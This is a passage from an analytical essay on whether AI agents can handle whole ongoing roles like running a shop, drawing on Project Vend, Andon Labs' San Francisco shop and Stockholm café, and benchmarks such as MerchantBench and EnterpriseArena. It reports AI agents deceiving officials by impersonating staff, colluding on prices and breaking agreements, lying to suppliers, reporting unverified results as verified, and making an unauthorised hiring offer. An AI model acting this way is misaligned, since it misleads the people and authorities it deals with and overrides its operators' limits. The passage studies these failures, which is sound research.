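Splitting has the advantage that starting each job with an empty context removes old mistakes from view, unless they are in the notes. Even then, a mistake may be easier to correct in a note than in the agent's own reasoning. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely corrected a false claim in a maths problem when it appeared as their own thought, but corrected the same claim much more often when it appeared as a user message, tool output or a memory entry. However, a model can check a sum by redoing it, whereas someone would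 have to go to the storeroom to discover that a note saying there are 41 pans is wrong.

A fresh start may also discard what an agent learned from fixing an earlier error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had already recovered from one error and then made another in the same task. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, so this doesn't prove that the agents learned anything. If they did, an agent that starts afresh would need a note about how it fixed the problem last time.

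### Where errors enter long runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages to see where agents break down. They collected over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They inserted extra steps into the operating system and database tasks. For websites and the robot, they joined several independent tasks into one, which is closer to a day's work in a shop.

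Success rates generally fell slowly as tasks were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. If errors were independent, an agent that succeeds at each task 90% of the time should complete two in a row 81% of the time and three 73% of the time, with each further task lowering the rate by slightly less than the last. A sudden drop instead suggests that the tasks interfere with each other, or that the agent can't keep track of them all. The published curves are for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer models would probably handle more tasks before the drop.

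One type of failure in the study is that earlier errors accumulate. For example, an agent working on a database builds a table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so the results are all too high, even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such errors to their source. Their first example is a run from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was using an administrator's chat account, which it renamed "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never got the code or changed the name back. In a real company, the next agent to look for Alex Turner could have written to the wrong account.

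The study covers 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The first error usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the runs where the researchers could measure it. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

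In 29 runs, an agent or tool detected a problem, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief and got stuck again.

This sounds worse for agents than it is, because the researchers studied only failed runs. A run in which an agent fully repaired its error would often have succeeded, and so wouldn't be in the sample. The researchers did find errors that agents repaired before a different error caused the failure, but the study can't provide a value for *r* because it leaves out successful runs. Also, an AI model, Claude, did the classifying, and no humans have yet checked a sample of its work.

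It is more useful as a guide to what might have helped. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs, a clear statement of the task at the start in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them in 43%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because the fault was usually in the plan or the instructions and the agent would have repeated it. These figures are judgements from reading the records, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

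### Checks between tasks

People who defend the decomposition argument can reasonably reply that errors spread only if nobody checks for them, and that the gap between two tasks is a natural place to check. Voting on every move kept the million-move Towers of Hanoi solution free of errors, and Bun's tests caught most of the faults in its translation.

How often someone looks matters as much as how carefully. Suppose again that each of the shop's twelve daily jobs has a 1% chance of corrupting the records, and that only a regular check can repair them:

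| Check | Share of the time that the records are sound |
|---|---|
| Every evening, finds every error | 94% |
| Every evening, has a 50% chance of finding a problem | 84% |
| Every week, finds every error | 67% |
| Every 30 days, finds every error | 27% |

A mediocre check every evening is better than a perfect one at the end of the month, but only if an error missed on Monday has a fair chance of being found on Tuesday. If the check always misses a certain kind of error, *r* is zero for that kind, and those errors accumulate no matter how often someone checks.

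Shops already have some good checks the agent can use, such as comparing the till with the sales, the bank statement with the accounts and the storeroom with the stock list. One side of each comparison comes from outside the agent's notes, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both. Asking a second agent to read the first one's notes is a much weaker check, because a false note can be consistent with everything else in the file. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness avoids this problem by inspecting the files and the screen directly.

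To catch an error like this, someone also has to compare the numbers. GPT-5.5 had those it needed to notice the missing packs of ibuprofen, but it never compared them.

Some errors can't be undone even after they're found. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but a shop can't take back an email or return a year's supply of pans if the supplier refuses them. Restoring the agent's own records can also do harm. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already carried out, including payments. In 92 of their own 95 runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so their study provides little evidence about mistakes that are hard to undo.

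Other errors go unchecked until it is too late. If the agent prices a pan too high, the only sign may be slow sales, which could also be due to the weather. If it promises a customer six pans by Saturday but doesn't write it down, the records will still match the till, the bank account and the storeroom, so no one at the shop will notice the mistake until she comes to collect the pans.

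## Do agents keep their priorities in order across many tasks?

Suppose the kitchenware shop buys pans for $20 and sells them for $30. A customer asks for 10% off and the agent agrees. The customer is happy and the shop still makes $7, so the task went well. But the shop sells 200 pans a month, and the profit has to cover $1,800 in rent. At full price, it makes $2,000. If every customer gets the discount, it makes $1,400, which doesn't cover the rent.

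The shop can afford 66 discounts a month, and the 67th leaves it a dollar short. The 67th customer is no different from the first, so an agent that considers only the current conversation has no reason to refuse the discount.

Another reply to the decomposition argument is that trade-offs between a role's standing priorities usually don't arise within a single task. These priorities include solvency, fair treatment of staff and customers, and obeying the law. An agent can do each task well, judged on its own, and still neglect the role, as when the bulk order of tomatoes left a shop unable to pay its rent.

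Agents can get priorities wrong in different ways. An agent may *forget* a priority, so that its context no longer mentions it. It may *drift*, so that the priority is still in its instructions but influences its decisions less as the work goes on. Or it may *misrank* the priority from the start, for example by always putting a customer's wishes above the shop's margin. A reminder should fix forgetting, and a fresh start with the same instructions should fix drift. Neither should help much with misranking, because the agent already knows about the priority but puts something else first. In real shops it can be hard to tell which happened, because nobody can rerun the week with one thing changed.

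### Discounts in the lunchroom

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The first shopkeeper, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop lost money at first and then improved.

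In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes Claudius's instructions, which told it to generate profits and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius still gave discount codes to people who asked and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many of them and selling them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

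Anthropic reports that one employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius may have forgotten that decision, because memory was a weak point of the setup. But its instructions always included the goal of making a profit. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. That would be misranking, which seems a more likely explanation than forgetting for most of the losses.

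For the second phase, the shop got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), a customer database, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also got a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of its weaknesses.

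Procedures helped more. Claudius now had to check costs and delivery times before answering a product request, so its prices went up, its promised waits got longer, and weeks with a loss became rare. In the pan example, this would mean looking up the margin before agreeing to a discount, which makes part of the standing priority a step in the task. It's hard to say how much the procedures contributed, since the models also got better and customers grew tired of pressing for deals.

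The agents did less well with the law. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a shoplifting report, Claudius offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage. A human shopkeeper might not have heard of the onion law either, but would probably know the minimum wage.

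The drift was clearest in the agents' conversations with each other. Cash had told Claudius to "execute with discipline", but some mornings the staff found that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

People still did a lot in both phases. They delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, and got the agents out of trouble with customers. Claudius also had to go through a human to buy anything.

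### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs then had an agent run a whole shop. The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna found painters, interviewed and chose the staff, and picked the stock. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026.

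SFist reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day but got an employee to come in at the last minute. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* dates the lapse to the day after the opening. Later that month, more scheduling problems closed the shop for three days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus up for sale.

The shop was also full of candles. Candles are sensible stock for a boutique, and any one of Luna's orders might have looked fine to someone checking it. But whether the shop has too many candles depends on all the other orders, just as whether it can afford a discount depends on how many it has already given.

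In August, Luna decided for the first time to dismiss an employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and had sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had only given warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually people at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory".

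This looks like forgetting, since a reminder was enough to change what Luna did. I don't think that can be the whole explanation, though.

Luna knew about the lateness all along, and a manager can tell without a handbook that a shop makes no sales while it is closed. The reminder also came with a pointed question about the employee, which may have suggested the answer. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner. Luna may have ranked patience with staff above keeping the shop open, much as Claudius put its customers' wishes above its profit margin.

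Customers had trouble too. The Next Web reports that two members of a digital psychiatry group in Boston tried to buy mugs in June, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks. Observer later reported Luna's own estimate of about $14,300 a month in costs and $6,000 to $8,000 in revenue. At that rate, even the full $100,000 would last only 12 to 16 months of a 36-month lease. In August the shop still hadn't made a profit. But the losses are weak evidence about how Luna ranks solvency, because the founders chose the lease, and the rent alone roughly equals the shop's revenue. They also left off the price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna, and they say they never expected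 a profit. Luna's ordering would be better evidence, particularly whether it orders less as the balance falls.

Petersson describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name answering sceptics, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" about broken tools or strategic uncertainties. Other accounts describe more human help. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits and legal matters. They formally employ the staff and, as bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports, sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Luna probably does make most of the small decisions, but in the one dismissal, it acted only after people had raised the matter.

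### A café that works in half-hour sessions

On 18 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona wakes up roughly every 30 minutes, reviews its tasks, answers email, makes decisions and goes dormant again, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Its job is already divided into short sessions, much as the decomposition argument describes.

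Mona got the permits, found suppliers and hired baristas, but it was bad at ordering. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who explains that Mona completely forgets past orders once they leave its context window. Other purchases had different causes. For example, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The canned ones would keep, but they were a poor ingredient for the sandwiches.

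Some of the mistakes affected the staff. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one delivery at 5 a.m. Mona also often messages the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. Still, one of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, calls Mona a surprisingly good boss in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. He has a lot of freedom and finds the job nicer than his earlier café jobs.

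Observer reports that Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence because it believed officials would give a human priority over an AI. According to PYMNTS, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city. Mona had a reason for doing this, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. It put getting the licence above being honest with the authorities, which might even have seemed like good work if judged by the task alone.

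The café started well, taking in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, and Observer described it as busy. But by mid-May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. In the newest report, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) found in November that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Ten customers a day would have to spend over 300 kronor each to match the average daily sales of the first two weeks. Novelty probably brought in many of the early visitors, so the decline may have little to do with Mona's priorities. Even a disciplined manager might struggle with so few customers, although attracting more is part of the job.

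### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study in which they gave agents a goal, added pressure against it and compared what the agents did. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline, either when something in the environment offers a competing goal or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end.

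The kitchenware shop can illustrate the second situation. The owner tells the agent to make a profit, but first to clear out last year's pans at low prices. By March the old pans are gone. If the agent still offers low prices in April, it has drifted, because a temporary tactic has become a habit. A researcher could measure this drift by comparing the agent's prices with those of another agent that had the same stock and instructions but never held the sale. If both agents charge too little, the problem is something other than drift.

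All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift more from their goals when they had to adapt over a long time and faced adversarial pressure. Agents of different capability also differed greatly in how well they kept to their goals. Further experiments suggested that the agents drifted because they matched patterns in the text more as their context window filled. Similarly, in the adding task, models made more mistakes after seeing a history full of wrong totals. An agent with a hundred discounts in its history may give the next one partly because it is continuing that pattern.

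*Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) builds on the same code and argues that contextual pressure can undermine agents' goals. If the pressure comes from the context, short sessions should reduce drift, just as they keep old mistakes out of view, which supports the decomposition argument. But as Mona's napkins show, an agent that no longer sees its old orders can't take them into account. Notes can carry over what matters, but if they record a hundred discounts as normal practice, they may also bring back the pattern.

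### Eleven broken agreements

So far the agents have mostly been too generous or too forgetful. Agents pursued profit much more steadily in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-business simulation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a machine for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

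When the models learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, they began coordinating prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its competitors and put pressure on them with discounts.

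Opus 5 stayed focused on its main aim for a year, and so met the role's requirement to stay solvent. It seems to have given less priority to keeping its agreements. With only three models, though, the results can't show that it made the most money because it broke them.

The count of broken agreements is also an imperfect measure of bad conduct. In the United States, it is generally illegal for competitors to agree on a minimum price. The offence was making such an agreement, and breaking it would have helped customers. An agent with its priorities in order would have refused to make one. Petersson adds that it is unclear whether the models realise they are in an experiment. A model that thinks the simulation is a game might behave differently with real customers.

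In an earlier simulation, an agent running on Claude also treated customers badly. It promised refunds that it never paid, and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms, Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports. In the office shop, by contrast, Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds. The models and settings were different, and real colleagues who keep asking for favours are harder to ignore than simulated ones. But training may be part of the reason. Barmann reports that Petersson told *Inc.* that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and follow goals. If so, a newer model given the same instructions may rank profit and customers differently.

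### Would written priorities be enough?

A defender of the decomposition argument can answer that the owner should write down the priorities and have the agent read them before every task, which is quick if they fit on a page. Premise 2 would then seem more plausible, because the agent would weigh each job against the same list.

This works well against forgetting. Luna had already written an attendance policy, and followed it once it looked it up. A harness could have automatically put a short version of the handbook into every session. Rereading the list may also help against drift, especially if each session starts with a fresh context.

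It helps much less with misranking. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it gave the stock away. According to Republic World, Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably and to be friendly and easygoing. An agent could follow both instructions and still not know how much profit to give up for friendliness. A strict order of priorities doesn't solve this either. An agent that always puts profit first should break an agreement whenever that is more profitable, while one that always puts agreements first has to go on fixing prices if it has foolishly agreed to.

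An instruction more specific than a list of priorities helped in the office shop. Claudius had to check costs before quoting a price, when the check could still change the quote. The kitchenware shop could go further and have ordinary software count the discounts and refuse the 67th. The agent could then be generous within limits without understanding the shop's finances. But someone has to keep the limit up to date, as with the value of cash in the tomato example, and the limit has to cover refunds and store credits too, or the agent may give the money away in another form.

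Solvency can be handled this way because it is measured in numbers. Obeying the law is harder to handle this way, since nobody at Anthropic would have thought to write a rule about onions. A general rule, such as asking a person before signing any unusual contract, would probably have caught that case, but it relies on the agent to notice that a contract is unusual and on the person to decide whether to sign it.

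Treating staff well is even harder. The café's owner could protect the baristas' evenings by forbidding messages after six. But if Mona has missed the wholesaler's deadline and the only delivery left is at five in the morning, it has to choose between calling a barista in on his day off and opening without bread.

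## Who marks where one task ends and the next begins?

A *task boundary* is the point at which one task counts as finished and another as begun. When METR tests an agent, the test's designer sets the boundaries by giving the agent written instructions and ending the run once it hands in its work. A worker in an ongoing role, such as a shopkeeper, mostly has to find them herself. She has to notice that something needs doing, decide when it is done well enough, and go back to it if she later learns something that changes what is needed. Luna's failure to schedule anyone for Andon Market's opening shows that an agent can miss a job it is able to do.

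### A cracked mug

One of the jobs in the kitchenware shop was to approve a refund for a cracked mug, which takes five minutes. Suppose the shop sold that mug in March. The customer paid, the courier delivered it, and the sale looked finished. In April she wrote that it had cracked the first time she poured boiling water into it. An agent that treats the refund as a separate task checks the receipt, returns her $10 and closes the case, which would satisfy anyone grading that task.

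But her message also bears on decisions the shop made long ago. If the batch is faulty, the mugs in the storeroom will crack too, and the supplier may give credit only for faults the shop reports within a few weeks. The shop's website may list the mug as safe for boiling water. The price may also be wrong. The shop buys the mug for $6 and makes $4 on each sale. If one customer in ten gets a refund and the returned mug is worthless, ten sales bring in $90 and cost $60, so the profit falls to $3 a mug.

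Nobody asks the agent to look into any of this, although each question would take only a few minutes. Reopening all of them after every refund would also be silly, because some refunds are for mugs that customers dropped.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do office and computer work, calls this dimension *work persistence*. At one end, the agent is no longer responsible once it delivers its result. At the other, it remains responsible, and later events can send it back to earlier results. As with bounded tasks and roles, the difference doesn't depend on how long the work takes.

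Even the refund can look finished too early. Xu and colleagues distinguish four stages of an action: the agent attempts it, the other system accepts it, it takes effect, and somebody checks the effect. An agent that stops after sending a refund request to the payment company may tell the customer that she has her money when she doesn't.

### A year of late news

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop where bad news arrives late, as it did with the mug. An agent runs the shop for 365 simulated days. It can choose from 98,843 real products on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, and the simulation bases demand for each on a year of actual orders. The agent offers up to 50 products at a time and holds no stock. When a customer orders a product, the simulation buys it from the supplier and sends it on. The shop starts with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit.

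Every twelve hours the simulation wakes the agent and gives it a summary of the shop and of recent changes. This starts a *decision window*, which lasts until the agent ends it. During the window the agent can use 26 tools, for example to search for products, change prices or look up orders. It can see quite soon that a supplier has raised a price, but refunds and bad reviews take longer to appear. At normal shipping speeds, up to twelve days can pass between an order and the complaint, and by then the agent may have gone through 24 decision windows.

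One complaint can affect the whole shop, because the shop's rating influences how many orders it gets. The rating starts at 4.0, with the weight of 20 past orders behind it. If the first customer gets a refund without returning the goods, this counts as two orders with a score of 1.5, and the new rating is

(20 × 4.0 + 2 × 1.5) / 22 = 3.77

Below 3.8, the shop loses 20% of its orders across all its products. One ordinary sale repairs this, but an early bad review takes three to repair.

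Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses and ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 simulated years. The first harness, ReAct, gives the model little beyond the 26 tools. The second, Hermes, adds code execution, planning and a richer memory, and lets the agent write and revise its own instructions. For comparison, three people who had never run an online shop each played through the year over five days, and a simple program with fixed rules ran the shop three times.

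The people finished with ¥217,610 on average. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached ¥59,460, or 27.3% of the people's average, and the fixed program made ¥24,480. The table shows each combination's average final assets and its Sustained Window Rate, a measure of how steadily it worked.

| Model | Assets in ReAct (¥ thousand) | Sustained Window Rate in ReAct | Assets in Hermes (¥ thousand) | Sustained Window Rate in Hermes |
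|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 99.4% | 52.9 | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 45.0% | 35.6 | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 53.3% | 42.3 | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 10.6% | 24.0 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 52.2% | 29.4 | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 11.1% | 59.5 | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 40.6% | 24.7 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 30.6% | 16.7 | 33.3% |

The people won by selling more, not by handling single orders better. Something went wrong with 12.5% of their orders, about the usual rate for the agents too. They earned roughly ¥23 per order, while Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes earned about ¥29, but they had nearly five times as many orders.

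Much of that probably came from changing what they sold. Shi and colleagues ranked all the products by demand each month and checked where the ones on offer fell. The people's products were on average in the 56th percentile in June and above the 80th in December and January. The agents improved less, or less consistently. As the people gained cash, they also tried more expensive products, and went back to cheaper ones when those didn't work out. Demand for electric fans and hot-water bags changes with the seasons, but customers don't tell the seller when to swap them.

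The comparison isn't entirely even. Someone who plays through a year in five days still remembers last month's prices well, while the agents worked from shortened histories. Three people are also a small sample.

### Thirteen windows out of sixty

For every 30-day period, Shi and colleagues calculate the share of decision windows in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools, even if only to look something up. The lowest share is the Sustained Window Rate. Thirty days have 60 windows, so a rate of 22.2% means the agent used a tool in about 13 windows during its worst 30 days.

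The people and the fixed program both had a rate of 100%, while the agents ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent may read the summary and correctly decide that nothing needs doing. Shi and colleagues therefore also read the records of what the agents did and why.

Several agents did less over time. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used the tools in 68% of windows at first and in 23% by the last quarter. Checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls. The agent still reacted to events, but rarely looked for new products or changed a price on its own initiative.

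Others treated the job as over or nearly over too soon. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that the shop couldn't recover, although it still had things to try. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the last day as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days to go. It discovered the mistake only when the simulation continued past day 285. No test of a single task would reveal these mistakes, because the run ends when the task does.

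In the runs that Shi and colleagues describe, responses to refunds varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings as they were. The people went further when a popular product caused trouble, removing it and then searching for a similar one to keep the customers.

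An agent can also reopen too much. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, when the simulation generates demand for each product separately. The model cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

### What a timer can't supply

The agents' activity fell, but the results don't fit well with the idea that they mostly need to be pushed to keep working. The fixed program never skipped a day, yet ten of the sixteen combinations of model and harness earned more than it did, one of them only barely. Every day, the program removed products that had gone a week without a sale or had supplier trouble, and replaced them using keywords from the market report. Its removal rules don't cover refunds, and 18% of its orders had a problem.

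The combination that earned the most, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, had a Sustained Window Rate of only 22.2%. Its three runs differed a lot, with a standard deviation of more than half the average, so it isn't an example of good management either. Across all sixteen combinations, the rank correlation between the rate and final assets is about 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few points.

The better harness didn't work by keeping agents busy either. On average, agents earned 53.3% more in Hermes than in ReAct, although their average Sustained Window Rate was slightly lower, at 39% compared with 43%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 99.4% to 66.1%, but it earned 29% more. Hermes adds several features, so the comparison can't show which helped. Excluding one model, Qwen3.7-Max, would reduce the average gain to 36%.

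The simulation already had a timer that woke all these agents twice a day. Mona wakes every half hour and still missed her wholesaler's deadlines. A timer ensures that the agent has a chance to act, but the agent still has to work out what needs doing at that point.

### One command a month

MerchantBench mixes whether an agent acts with how well it chooses products. EnterpriseArena, a test from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), separates the two better. It puts agents in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, the agent must choose between closing the books, asking investors or lenders for money, and passing. It can also make up to 20 enquiries, but these return outdated reports and unsorted records unless it has closed the books recently. If the company runs out of cash, the test ends with a score of zero.

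To close the books, the agent only has to give one command, and the simulation produces exact financial statements. In a month when the agent isn't raising money, the command takes up a turn that would otherwise go unused. So if an agent fails to close the books, it isn't because the task is hard.

Two finance professionals, with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, closed the books in 94.3% of their turns, and both kept the company in business for all eleven years. The eleven models closed the books in 0% to 28.1% of their turns, with an average of about 12.5%. (The 19.3% average that Han and colleagues report includes the humans.) The models passed in 58% to 99% of their turns, and only 16% of their runs lasted to the end.

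GPT-5.4 passed on acting 99.1% of the time. In the run that Han and colleagues examined, it studied the company at the start, was still relying on the figures from that study 27 months later, and then did nothing until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B failed despite making repeated forecasts. It never closed the books, so it never detected how optimistic its first plan had been.

Neglected bookkeeping alone doesn't explain why the companies failed. Mistral-Small-24B closed the books in 20.1% of its turns and never survived, while Gemini 3.1 Pro closed them in 10% and survived half the time. The humans also built up far more cash before the economy turned. Several of the models were already small or old when the test came out in March 2026, and stronger ones might do much better. Still, unlike the two professionals, most of the models apparently needed to be told that accounts have to be closed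 every month.

### Schedules, alerts and checklists

A defender of the decomposition argument can answer that telling an agent where tasks begin and end takes little effort. The company could add one line to the instructions telling the agent to close the books in every month when it isn't raising money. Han and colleagues didn't try this, but it would probably have fixed the most obvious failure. Ordinary software can also mark many boundaries. A calendar can start the monthly accounts, a stock system can send an alert when pans run low, and a checklist can set out the conditions for counting a refund as finished.

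Tests already include some of this help. Fan and colleagues explain that each new day in E-Commerce Bench begins with the news, the time and, if necessary, a reminder that the bank balance no longer covers the day's running costs. The agent is therefore told about a shortfall even if it never checks for one.

The cracked mug needs a slightly more sophisticated alert. Suppose that customers return 2% of a good product and 10% of a faulty one, and the shop sells 40 of each product a month. If the software opens a review at the third return in a month, it catches 78% of the faulty products in their first month and wrongly flags about 5% of the good ones. With a hundred good products, that makes four or five unnecessary reviews a month, which a small shop could handle. If it opens a review at the first return, it catches nearly every faulty product but also flags 55% of the good ones.

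So a simple rule could reopen the right sale most of the time. But someone has to know the normal return rate, pick the threshold and record which product each return belongs to. The rule also covers only returns, so it won't trigger if customers keep the bad mugs and never buy again.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test by Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, shows how agents perform when nothing alerts them to a change. Its 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip or following a dispute with a landlord, cover a median of 29 simulated days. Messages, reports and reminders wake the agent, but about a fifth of the events change something silently. For example, an airline delays a flight in the booking system without telling anyone, so the agent finds out only if it rechecks the booking. Seven models passed between 16.0% and 33.6% of the checks on whether they acted without prompting. They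 also failed most of the other checks, so silent changes explain only part of their low scores. Even the best of them, Claude Opus 5, passed 44.9% of the checks tied to a single stage of a task.

Some boundaries are known in advance but have no date. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to share some slides once they have approval. The agent should send them when it receives notice of the approval, not when a related discussion about revising them comes up. The paper's system keeps a list of such intentions, each with its condition and the messages it is based on. When something new happens, the system decides separately whether to act, find out more or wait. It crosses a one-time intention off the list once the agent has acted on it, and keeps the recurring ones.

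Compared with no memory, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's hit rate on delayed intentions from 43% to 70% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 22.5% to 10%. More memory doesn't always improve timing. An ordinary memory system called MemoryOS raised the hit rate of a smaller Claude Haiku model from 48% to 60%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 58% to 84%. With the list of intentions, the same model had a 64% hit rate and a 7.5% false-alarm rate. This is good evidence that a harness can help an agent act at the right moment, at least when somebody has said what the agent should eventually do, which nobody has done with the mugs.

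The agent could also write the rules itself. In 17 of the 24 Hermes runs of MerchantBench, the agents wrote procedures for running the shop based on their experience. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down what to do in every window, from collecting evidence to revising the product range, and updated these procedures 7 to 15 times per run. Other agents accumulated duplicate procedures. Writing procedures did not guarantee success. Kimi K2.6 wrote one in all three runs but was the only model that earned less in Hermes than in ReAct, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote none and earned 11.5% more in Hermes.

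In a long-established kind of business, such as a shop, the agent may not have to write many alert rules itself, because a company that sells shop software can spread the work of writing good ones over thousands of customers. That makes the decomposition argument more plausible for shops than for a new kind of job, but it also means that whoever writes the rules has taken over part of the agent's role. The owner of the kitchenware shop could write the rule about returns in a minute, but she would probably think of it only after the first batch of mugs had cracked.

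## Does skill at short tasks predict performance in a whole role?

No task in the kitchenware shop takes more than ten minutes, and the best agents' time horizons on software tasks are now well over a working day. If the decomposition argument holds and those horizons carry over to shopkeeping, these agents should already be able to run a small shop well.

Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm, has tested agents on a simulated vending machine since February 2025. A vending machine is about the smallest kind of shop, with no staff, no opening hours and room for about a dozen products.

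### Easy jobs and an email to the FBI

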